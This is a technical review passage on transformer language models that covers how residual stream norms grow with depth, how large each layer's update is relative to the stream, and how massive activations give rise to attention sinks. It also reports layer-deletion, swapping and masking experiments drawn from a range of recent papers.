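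None of this yet explains exponential growth, because a pre-norm layer's output doesn't automatically stay at 30% of the current norm as that norm grows. The layer's input has a fixed scale, so its weights put a ceiling $B$ on the norm of its output. If every layer had the same ceiling, the norm after $L$ layers could be at most $\|h_0\| + LB$, which is linear growth. Exponential growth can continue through many layers only if later layers write more than earlier ones. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that the activations of a pre-norm model trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) grow at most exponentially with depth, but it doesn't show that real models come near this limit.

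Figliolia and Millidge tried to make each layer's update proportional to the current length of the stream by multiplying the layer's output by that length. Because the outputs were strongly aligned with their inputs, the gains compounded from layer to layer and training became very unstable.

### Larger weights, or something that survives normalisation

Heimersheim and Turner's first idea was that attention outputs would grow with the stream automatically. For a fixed pattern of attention, the output is a linear function of the input, so an input twice as long gives an output twice as long. They dropped this idea because normalisation removes the input's length. They were left with two possible explanations:

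- The weights of later layers are larger, or in some other way produce larger outputs from inputs of the same size.
- Some property of the stream, such as the number of features it contains, survives normalisation and makes later layers write more.

They used two four-number vectors, $\tfrac12(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ and $\tfrac12(-1, 1, 1, 1)$, to illustrate how such a property could survive. Both have norm 1, but by their definition the first contains one feature and the second two. A layer with one sigmoid neuron for each feature produces an output of norm 1.12 for the first vector and 1.41 for the second. So if features accumulate with depth, the layers' outputs could grow too, even if their weights stay the same size.

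To test this for attention, they measured the Frobenius norm of the matrix that determines what each head writes, for all 25 heads in each layer of GPT-2 XL. This norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and it indicates how large an output the matrix gives for a random input. The norms rose with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which supports the explanation in terms of weights. But when they applied all 25 matrices to random vectors and summed the results, the total was five times larger than the real attention output. The matching growth rates are therefore good evidence that the weights explain the trend, but they don't fully explain the size of the outputs.

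Heimersheim and Turner also fed random vectors of a standard length to the MLP in every layer, so that any growth in the outputs had to come from the layers themselves. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as the real MLP outputs. They were again much larger than the real ones, because random inputs activated about four times as many neurons. Heimersheim and Turner acknowledge that random vectors might in some sense contain more features than real activations, so the test doesn't completely rule out the other explanation.

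The source of the growth within the MLP was also unclear. The norms of its weight matrices rose much more slowly than 4.5% a layer, but the share of active neurons rose exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, even on random inputs. That rise is still a property of the trained layers, but it isn't the same as having larger weights. Heimersheim and Turner's findings in GPT-2 XL are less tidy than the summary by Ferrando and colleagues, in which the matrices that write to the stream grow at a similar rate to the stream and those that read from it stay constant.

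Newer work supports the view that training produces the growth. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variance of the stream in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from initialisation until it had seen 6.3 billion tokens. At the start, the variance of the pre-norm model grew linearly with depth, so the norm grew with the square root of depth. As training went on, the variance began to grow exponentially with depth. The architecture stayed the same, so the change must have come from what the layers had learned.

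MLPs seem to contribute more to this growth than attention. In GPT-2 XL, MLP outputs were larger at every layer and kept growing by about 4.5% per layer, while attention outputs fell below that trend around layer 30. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) measured the variance of both outputs during the training of 16- and 32-layer models, and it likewise rose faster with depth for MLPs.

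Part of the growth may come from the normalisation gain $\gamma$. Heimersheim and Turner couldn't separate it from the weights, because their software merges the gain into the matrix that follows it. Weight decay penalises large matrices, but developers often exempt the gain, so raising the gain can increase a layer's output without adding to the penalty. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, suspect that this happens. In their ordinary GPT model with half a billion parameters, deeper layers received inputs with larger norms as training progressed, and they attribute the large outputs behind this mainly to the gain.

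*LayerRoPE* found that gains generally grow with depth in 16 trained language models from nine families, most clearly at the MLPs. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the coordinates follow nearly the same rising curve. This fits the explanation in terms of weights, which predicts larger gains in later layers. But the sample also included post-norm models, which reset the length of the stream at every layer, so a growing stream can't be the only reason for growing gains. The paper interprets the gain as a signal of each layer's depth in the network.

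### Overshadowing old content

Heimersheim and Turner also had a favoured explanation for why the norm grows, which they described as a guess. It may help a model to clear outdated information from the stream and make room for new information. Removing a vector $v$ by adding $-v$ is difficult because a layer receives only the normalised stream, from which the length of $v$ in the raw stream can't be recovered. It's easier to write all new content slightly larger. The old content then stays in the stream but makes up a shrinking share of it, so normalisation passes less and less of it on to later layers.

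Overshadowing is slow when the norm grows 4.5% per layer. A vector written once loses half of its size relative to the residual stream after 16 layers and 80% after 36. Losing 95% would take 68 layers, and GPT-2 XL has only 48. Overshadowing also shrinks the relative size of everything else written earlier, including information that later layers still use. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that a few components might amplify the information worth keeping, but they had no evidence of this.

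Cancelling may also be easier than they assumed. Suppose the stream contains a feature of size $s$. A sublayer receives it at size $s/\mathrm{RMS}(h)$ and can learn to write it back with the opposite sign, multiplied by a constant $c$. The fraction that remains is then

$$1 - \frac{c}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} .$$

If $c$ equals the typical RMS at that layer, a token whose stream is 5% longer than usual keeps only about 5% of the feature. The last-token norms that Dalili and colleagues measured often varied this little. At such positions, a single layer could remove about 95% of a feature, more than overshadowing could remove over the whole depth of GPT-2 XL. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a layer can match the norm of the stream only on average, so it writes too much or too little when a token's norm is unusual. Cancellation would therefore be imprecise for those tokens but still possible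 for the rest.

Another difficulty is that the norm falls in the late layers of some EleutherAI models. By the formula above, this can happen only if layers write vectors that partly cancel what is already in the stream. Heimersheim and Turner noticed the problem and proposed that these models had learned to predict the norm of the stream.

They also argued from weight decay that norm growth ought to bring some benefit, but the argument became much weaker when they learned that weight decay often isn't applied to the LayerNorm gain. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so if larger outputs need larger weights, it should discourage growth. Yet norms still grew in OPT and GPT-Neo, which used a decay of 0.1, and in Pythia, which used 0.01.

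Franke and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which doesn't involve deleting anything. The sum of $L$ independent contributions of norm 1 has a norm of about $\sqrt L$, so the next layer must write something of about that size to have a comparable influence, which makes the stream longer still. Taken literally, the argument predicts too much growth, because the norm would rise by 41% a layer if every layer wrote a perpendicular vector as long as the stream. Real layers evidently write smaller vectors, but the argument still gives a reason for outputs to grow, and it applies whether the new content replaces the old or adds to it.

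It's also unclear whether growth helps. *LayerRoPE* trained several 1.3-billion-parameter models and averaged each model's scores over eight tasks. Plain pre-norm scored 48.0, and a version that restrains growth by normalising sublayer outputs scored 51.6. The paper's own design scored 52.6, with a stream variance 4 to 100 times that of its pre-norm counterpart. Scores were better both when growth was restrained and when it was increased, so the amount of growth probably doesn't explain the improvement.

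### Growth in newer models

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports how much the norm grew in three models, the newest being Qwen3-8B-Base (2025), both in total across the layers it analysed and per layer. It also fits a linear model of how activations change from one layer to the next and derives a growth rate from it.

| Model | Total growth | Measured growth per layer | Growth per layer in the fitted model |
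|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3-fold | 11.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5-fold | 7.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4-fold | 32.6% | 29.1% |

According to the paper, the last two columns agree to within a few percent. This is true of the growth factors, but Gemma's factors of 1.077 and 1.107 correspond to growth of 7.7% and 10.7%, and the second is more than a third larger than the first.

The per-layer growth rates also can't cover the same layers as the totals. At 32.6% a layer, the norm of Qwen3-8B-Base would rise 4.4-fold in just over five layers, and almost 20,000-fold over the 35 steps between its first and last layers. GPT-2 small would need 14 layers at 11.1% to reach its total, but it has only 12. The totals are the better guide. If the total for Qwen3-8B-Base covers nearly the whole model, its norm grows by about 4% a layer on average, close to the rate for GPT-2 XL. The paper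 fits each layer separately and doesn't claim that one rate holds throughout. It found that a single fit for all layers predicted activations worse.

The total growth in the norm doesn't show how it changes from layer to layer. Suppose the norm rises fourfold over 30 layers. Halfway through, it will have doubled if growth is exponential, reached 2.5 times its starting value if growth is linear, and reached 2.9 times if it follows the square root of depth. The same limitation applies to the ninefold growth that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found in Llama by comparing five sampled layers, deliberately excluding the last ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, projected the activations of three Llama chat models onto a few main directions and saw them move steadily outward with depth, which is consistent with any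 of these growth curves.

The norm of the residual stream probably doesn't grow at a constant rate in large current models. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the size of each layer's update relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and rises again only in the last few layers. Growth could stay constant only if the angle between update and stream changed by just enough to compensate. The norm more likely grows fast in the first half, slowly through most of the second, and, if the final updates aren't directed against the stream, faster again at the end.

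Models that normalise sublayer outputs follow another pattern. Kim and colleagues show that if each normalised output adds about the same amount of variance, the variance grows roughly linearly with depth, and they observed this growth in models they trained this way. The norm then grows roughly with the square root of depth, much as in an untrained network. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use this design, which fits the small total for Gemma-2-2B in the table. The square root is only an approximation because the learned gain on each output can vary from layer to layer.

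The norm therefore grows roughly exponentially over long stretches of many trained pre-norm models, but not in every layer or every current architecture. The 4.5% rate applies to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, so anyone who needs the norm at a particular layer of another model has to measure it. Even very recent papers don't always provide these norms. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* covers five sizes of Qwen3.5, but its similarity measure ignores the overall scale of activations and so can't provide their norm profiles.

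The first token's norm still follows its own curve. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports that in Llama-3.2-3B it drops from a plateau of 594 in the middle layers to 248 at layer 27, much like the late fall that Heimersheim and Turner saw in GPT-2 XL. But layer 27 is the model's last, so the drop could partly be an artefact of the final normalisation. Mistral-7B-v0.3 has a lower peak of 265, but in both models the peak is about 14 times the norm of later tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that the first token's norm peaks at 11 times that of later tokens at layer 7 in Gemma-3-12b, compared with 310 times at layer 2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

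## How much each layer adds relative to what is already there

The norm of the residual stream doesn't show how much any one layer changes it. For that, the layer's output has to be compared with the stream it joins. The relative update of layer $l$ is

$$r_l = \frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|},$$

the norm of everything the layer writes divided by the norm of the stream that enters it. Because the next normalisation discards length, later layers mostly respond to how far the update turns the stream. If $\theta$ is the angle between the update and the stream, the stream turns by an angle $\varphi$, where

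$$\tan\varphi = \frac{r\sin\theta}{1 + r\cos\theta}.$$

Suppose an early and a late layer write these updates:

| Layer | Norm before | Norm of update | Cosine with stream | Relative update | Turn | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 26.6° | 22.4 |
| Late | 400 | 40 | 0 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 402 |
| Late, partly aligned | 400 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.2° | 433 |

The late layer's vector is four times as long, but it turns the stream only about a fifth as far. If the vector points partly along the stream, it turns the stream even less, because that part of the vector only makes the stream longer.

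### How long old outputs stay useful

Outputs written earlier make up a shrinking share of the stream as it grows. Turner wanted to know how many layers back a model still needs them. He defined the truncated residual stream from layer $n_1$ to layer $n_2$ as the sum of what only those layers write:

$$h_{n_1:n_2}(x) = \sum_{i=n_1}^{n_2} \left(\mathrm{attn}_i(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_i(x)\right).$$

The effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ for which every layer $n \ge k$ can read $h_{(n-k):n}$ instead of the full stream without a qualitative change in the model's outputs or abilities. If the horizon were short, later layers would build mainly on the layers just before them, so most of the model's computations would have to pass through many layers in sequence.

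Joseph Miller tested this by limiting how many layers back the sublayers of GPT-2 models could read. GPT-2 small seemed too small to have a horizon. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the loss fell smoothly from almost 9 at the shortest horizons towards its normal value of 3.14, most steeply between horizons of 10 and 25. The model therefore uses outputs from well over ten layers back. At the 4.5% growth rate reported earlier, an output keeps 64% of its relative size after 10 layers and 33% after 25, so it remains large enough to affect later layers.

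The longer horizons are hard to interpret because a horizon of $k$ leaves all layers before layer $k$ unaffected, so at $k = 25$ the restriction applies to less than half of GPT-2 XL. Truncation also reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation scales the remaining outputs up more than it did in training. Some of the extra loss may come from this change of scale rather than from missing information.

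### The change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured relative updates in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The stream's norm grew rapidly, but sublayer outputs grew more slowly. Relative updates dropped near mid-depth, most sharply for attention.

The direction of the updates changed at about the same place. The first layer wrote almost perpendicular to the stream, and the next few layers wrote mostly along it. Through the rest of the first half, the cosine between the update and the stream was mostly negative, so these layers tended to remove existing content. The cosine turned positive near the middle. By the formula above, later layers therefore turn the stream even less than their small relative updates suggest. However, a positive cosine doesn't rule out new content. If a layer strengthens one feature and writes a new one at right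 angles to the stream, only the first affects the cosine's sign.

To find out what depends on each layer, Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, ran it again with layer $s$ skipped, and compared what every later layer wrote. If $\bar h$ is the stream in the second run, the change at layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}.$$

The effect of skipping a layer was measured as the maximum change over tokens and prompts, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still register. Skipping an early layer changed later layers' outputs a lot. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers' outputs little, but it affected the predicted probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers therefore appear to do important work that is largely independent of other late layers.

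They then skipped each layer only for tokens up to some position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. They also decoded a prediction from the stream at every layer, and it began to approach the final prediction about halfway through the model. They suggest that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's stream with an average, uninformative one. On an arithmetic problem, the replacement affected the answer when made before about the middle of the model and had little effect when made later.

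An intervention on the prompt's tokens may therefore have little effect in the second half of such a model, even if it rotates their residual streams by a large angle. The same intervention could still do damage at the token from which the model predicts the next word, so whether a late layer is safe depends partly on which positions are changed.

These results come mostly from one model and a handful of maths problems. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from the activations of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. This is some reason to compare models by relative depth rather than layer number.

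### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that the growing stream causes this weakness of deep layers. Their argument starts from the derivative of a pre-norm sublayer $f$ with respect to the stream $x$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left[x + f(N(x))\right] = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial N}\,\frac{\partial N}{\partial x}.$$

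The identity matrix $I$ comes from carrying the stream forward unchanged. The sublayer's contribution is the second term, which contains a factor of about $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates. If $\sigma$ rises from 2 to 40 and nothing else changes, the second term shrinks to a twentieth of its size. The layer then passes on small changes in its input almost unchanged and contributes little to training. *Mix-LN* (2024) had already made a version of this argument. Sun and colleagues also measured the derivatives in LLaMA2-7B and found that they come closer to the identity with depth.

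They say in their abstract that the variance grows exponentially, but they prove only that its growth is between linear and exponential. The formula behind the proof suggests slower than exponential growth. Ignoring constants, it multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/\sigma$ at each layer, which raises $\sigma$ by about one half, so the norm would grow roughly linearly.

A larger problem is that the argument assumes sublayer outputs stay the same size. Trained layers can write larger vectors as the stream's norm grows, and in GPT-2 XL they do. As shown earlier, perpendicular updates produce steady exponential growth only if the relative update stays constant. If the norm grows with the square root of depth, relative updates shrink as $1/\sqrt l$. A steep norm profile is therefore not evidence that late layers add little. Late layers add relatively little when their outputs grow more slowly than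 the stream's norm, as in Llama 3.1 70B.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies each layer's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the layer's index. Layer 4 receives its input at half the usual scale and layer 25 at a fifth. Each layer therefore adds less to the residual stream, which keeps the stream's norm smaller. In a 130-million-parameter model, the scaling reduced the variance after the last layer from about 175 to 25. It also lowered the perplexity of a one-billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71. Deleting deep layers did more harm with the scaling than without it. The theory doesn't explain this greater harm, because the bound on the scaled model's derivative also levels off at a constant. It levels off because its terms shrink at least as fast as $\ell^{-3/2}$.

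A later replication found no such benefit for the deep layers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters with and without LayerNorm Scaling. The models with LayerNorm Scaling depended less on their late layers than the models without it did, and reached their best accuracy at an earlier layer. At 1.7 billion parameters, LayerNorm Scaling lowered accuracy on maths word problems from 13.75% to 11.0% but raised accuracy on a set of synthetic reasoning tasks from 34.8% to 44.4%.

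Kapl and colleagues also trained models by starting with a few layers and repeatedly inserting copies of the middle ones. On a task that required tracking the values of variables, the ordinary 24-layer model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. All of these models were pre-norm, so pre-norm doesn't make weak late layers inevitable, though it may make them more likely. Depth also matters. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* compared models of the same width and found that deeper ones made less use of their layers.

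### Architectures with other profiles

Normalising each sublayer's output before adding it, as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 do, slows the growth of the stream but does not by itself stop relative updates from shrinking with depth. If every layer adds the same amount of variance, the relative update at layer $l$ is about $1/\sqrt l$, or 0.5 at layer 4 and 0.14 at layer 50. The learned gain on the output can offset this, so the actual profile has to be measured. Kim and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter models with this design averaged 56.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for plain pre-norm, and that the streams at different layers were less redundant.

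The norm-agnostic network of Figliolia and Millidge controls the relative update directly. It stores the stream's direction as a vector of fixed length and its norm as a separate number. Each layer computes an output, removes the part that lies along the stream, and rescales the rest to the length of the stream. It then multiplies the result by a learned strength $\alpha_l$ and a factor $m_l$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. The norm therefore grows by

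$$\frac{\|h_{l+1}\|}{\|h_l\|} = \sqrt{1 + \alpha_l^2 m_l^2},$$

and the relative update is simply $\alpha_l m_l$, whatever the norm. In their tests on models with 18 to 40 layers, the total angle through which the stream turned rose about in proportion to depth. In ordinary models it levelled off. The new design reached a lower training loss at every depth, with the largest gain in the deepest models, but of seven benchmarks only HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge improved every time. The models were small, with 150 million parameters active per token, and nobody outside the company had a part in these tests. In such a model, a vector of fixed length added to the direction would have the same relative size at every layer.

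*LayerRoPE*, a preprint of October 2026, argues that growth is useful and that the learned gains encode each layer's depth. It replaces each layer's separate gain with a shared one, which it scales and rotates according to the layer's index. The trained layers scale down what they read from the stream and scale up what they write to it. The test of depth used narrow models with 48 to 512 layers and at most 111 million parameters. Plain pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers, and both LayerNorm Scaling and output normalisation got worse beyond 96. LayerRoPE improved almost all the way to 512 layers, even though its streams grew more than those of the other methods.

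The same preprint reports that models trained with LayerNorm Scaling learn gains that largely undo the fixed factor, which could help explain why Kapl and colleagues found so little benefit. The evidence that a large residual stream norm does no harm in itself is stronger than the evidence that layers need it as a depth signal. If layers also write larger updates, those updates can stay large relative to the stream however much its norm grows. Comparing relative updates directly would test this, but the preprint reports variance instead.

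*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family with several residual streams for each token. Its design, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, keeps $n$ streams as the rows of a matrix $X_l$ and updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l).$$

$A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The entries of $B_l$ are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1, so mixing alone can't raise the total norm. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) explains that this constraint prevents uncontrolled amplification across streams.

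For such a model, a single relative update per layer can't describe every stream. One stream may change a lot and another hardly at all, and mixing can change both even if the layer writes nothing. Suppose we add a vector $v$ to the first of two streams, and each mixing step keeps 90% of a stream and exchanges 10%. If the layers didn't respond to $v$, the first stream would contain about $0.55v$ after ten steps and the second about $0.45v$. The sum would still be $v$, because the columns of $B_l$ sum to 1, but each layer would read the combination its own $A_l$ selects. According to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to study how trained models use these streams.

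### Deleting and swapping layers

If layers with small relative updates are safe to disturb, deleting one should do little harm. Sun and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested them on MMLU. Deleting an early layer often lowered the score a lot. For many layers beyond the 18th, deletion caused almost no loss, and occasionally the score rose. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, deleting deep layers did the most damage. Sun and colleagues found the same reversal between two small models they trained, which differed only in where normalisation was applied.

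They also measured the angle between the streams at different layers and divided it by 180 degrees. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers were less than 0.2 from the layer before. If these values are literal angles, 0.2 is 36 degrees, which is a loose threshold because a perpendicular update would have to be 73% as long as the stream to turn it that far. The 0.6 they report between neighbouring layers trained with LayerNorm Scaling would be 108 degrees, which would require an update longer than the stream and largely opposed to it. The plotted values may have been rescaled, so they are more useful for comparing layers than as angles.

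The choice of test affects how harmless a deletion looks. MMLU measures only which answer the model ranks highest, whereas Csordás and colleagues compared the full predicted probabilities and found late layers as important as early ones. They also cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU but a larger one on maths. Someone who relied on MMLU alone to set a capability budget (the largest loss an intervention is allowed to cause) could miss serious damage.

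Swapping layers gives similar results. If two neighbouring layers each turn the stream only slightly, each still receives almost its usual input after a swap, and the sum of their outputs doesn't depend on their order. Kapl and colleagues found that swapping single layers did little harm except near the input. But when they swapped blocks of eight middle layers in the ordinary 24-layer model, accuracy fell to chance. Small updates add up. Eight updates, each 0.1 of the stream's norm, total 0.28 of the norm if they are perpendicular to one another and 0.8 if they are aligned.

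Some layers may also be removable because they are redundant rather than idle. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth and suggests that many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. Removing one such layer would do little harm. But averaging would not correct for an intervention that pushed all of them in the same direction, because it reduces independent errors, not shared ones. A steering vector added early enters every later layer's input, so it could cause shared errors.

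The grown models in Kapl and colleagues' study are a more direct counterexample. In each block of four middle layers, attention's relative contribution was lowest in the first layer and highest in the last. Apart from the earliest layers, however, skipping the second layer of a block disrupted later computations the most. Kapl and colleagues suspect that this layer prepares features for the third, which depends on almost all the layers before it. They measured the size of attention's contribution alone, not the layer's whole update, but a small contribution can evidently matter a great deal if later layers rely on it.

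Deletion also makes layers with small updates look more tolerant than they may be. Deleting a layer removes what it would have written, so the size of the disturbance, relative to the stream's norm, is the layer's relative update. Deleting a layer with $r = 0.5$ is therefore a disturbance five times as large as deleting one with $r = 0.1$. If it does more harm, the layer may be more fragile, or the larger disturbance may explain the difference. Steering avoids this problem because the experimenter can choose the size of the added vector and match its relative dose (its norm divided by the stream's typical norm) across layers.

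## Massive activations at a few tokens and coordinates

Relative dose relies on a typical norm at each layer, but in most language models a few tokens have norms far from typical. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token of a text has values of about 2,600 and −1,500 at two of its 4,096 coordinates, while the median absolute value is 0.2. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of such values. It loosely defines a massive activation as one with an absolute value above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median at that layer. In a short text, LLaMA2-7B had at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 values at each layer.

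A massive activation occupies one coordinate of one token and can appear within a single layer. It is separate from the general growth of the norm with depth, which affects ordinary tokens and builds up over many layers. Massive activations also differ from outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues searched for outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, using an earlier definition based on how often a coordinate exceeds 6. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these coordinates had massive activations.

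LLaDA-8B is a language model that fills in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that one of its coordinates is very large at every position, up to five times the next largest. Removing that coordinate made the model repeat itself on any prompt. Removing the largest coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy only slightly on a small set of maths problems, but several of Llama's coordinates are of similar size, so the test left most of them in place.

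### Zero is harmful, the mean is not

To locate massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through each model. In LLaMA2-7B, the values appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B they appear at layer 4. The affected coordinates are the same in every text, but the affected tokens depend on the model:

- In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations.
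- In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or newline has them too.
- In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they also occur at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

Sun, Chen and colleagues then overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the model continue as usual.

| Model | New value | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
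| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean over 100 texts | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. The models therefore depend on the massive activations but not on their variation between texts, which is small. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation of the largest one is about 1% of its mean. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that enter the computation regardless of the input.

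### From a large value to an attention sink

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of other tokens' attention although it has little relevant content. Each attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token that the current token can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its token gets. The current token's attention shares must sum to 1, so the head has to distribute all of the attention even if no earlier token is relevant.

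Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so what an early attention sublayer writes for it doesn't depend on the rest of the text. These sublayers turn its vector towards one particular direction. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when they came first. Periods and newlines can follow the same path, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.
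2. An early MLP strongly amplifies that direction and writes huge values at a few coordinates.
3. The values stay in the running sum. Middle layers typically add a hundredth to a thousandth as much at those coordinates.
4. Normalisation divides the vector by an RMS that depends almost entirely on the massive activations. The other coordinates shrink nearly to zero, so later sublayers receive almost the same input for the first token of any text.
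5. The same input gives the same key. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than they match other keys, and the first token becomes a sink.
6. Near the end of the model, one or more sublayers write values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations.

The fourth step is easy to check for LLaMA2-7B. Values of 2,557 and −1,507 at two of the 4,096 coordinates give an RMS of about 46. Normalisation divides every coordinate by this RMS, so before the gain is applied, the two large values become 55 and −33, and a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004.

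A head also computes a value vector for each token, and attention passes on these vectors. Sun, Chen and colleagues separated the part of LLaMA2-7B's attention output that came from the tokens with massive activations. Within a layer, this part was nearly the same at every later token and across different texts. Sinks therefore add a nearly constant vector to the residual stream in each layer. Zeroing the massive activations probably does so much harm because it removes these vectors from every later layer and shifts attention to other tokens.

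### The emergence layer

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the layer where massive activations first appear the "massive emergence layer". To find it, they plot the norm of the affected token after each layer and look for a sudden jump, often several hundredfold. In Qwen3-4B it was layer 7 for every kind of text they tried, at lengths from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. It was layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found layer 7 for Qwen3-8B.

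The layer where massive activations emerge is less certain in Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues report layer 6 for the base version and layer 7 for the instruction-tuned one. But *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that the first token's norm already peaks at layer 2. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, also find that massive activations emerge in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone planning to intervene near this layer should first measure where it is.

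The jump is possible because most current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of its input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x\big).$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so if the part of $x$ along a suitable direction doubles, both factors double and the output quadruples. Normalisation limits the overall size of $x$, but its gain can enlarge the coordinates that drive this growth. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the gain at layer 7 enlarged the first token far more than other tokens. Removing this normalisation step made the massive activation much smaller but did not prevent it. When they removed that layer's MLP, large values appeared in the middle of the model and then faded.

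As part of their explanation, Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat SiLU as if it left its input unchanged for the affected tokens. Mao and colleagues tested this in six models and found it roughly true only in LLaMA-2-7B, where the cosine between SiLU's input and output was 0.97, compared with 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The disagreement is limited, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the details for LLaMA-2-7B and note that they differ in other models. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input.

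Mao and colleagues attribute the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's normalised input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other tokens. All other coordinates at the first token were below 2 in magnitude. They also gave the MLP random vectors. The output contained massive activations when they moved each vector's largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other coordinates.

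They then overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences and measured the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was normally 0.89, and it fell to about 0.46 at values of −7.5 or lower. It stayed near 0.89 for values down to −2.5, so setting the coordinate to zero would not have removed the sink. Changing this coordinate can therefore switch off the massive activation. But other tokens have values near zero at coordinate 894 without developing massive activations, so the rest of the first token's vector must also help trigger it.

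### What happens when the first token changes

In Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation keeps almost the same norm through the middle layers after the emergence layer, and its direction hardly depends on the text. Shi and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because a fixed key can't adapt to the input. Their method, WeMask, zeroes the coordinates of the first token's attention input that have the largest normalisation gains.

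The benefits of masking are small. Masking 10% to 70% of the coordinates in all layers from the emergence layer on raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks from 64.43% to at most 64.91%. In a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking without further training slightly lowered all five scores. These results don't show that a fixed first token does much harm.

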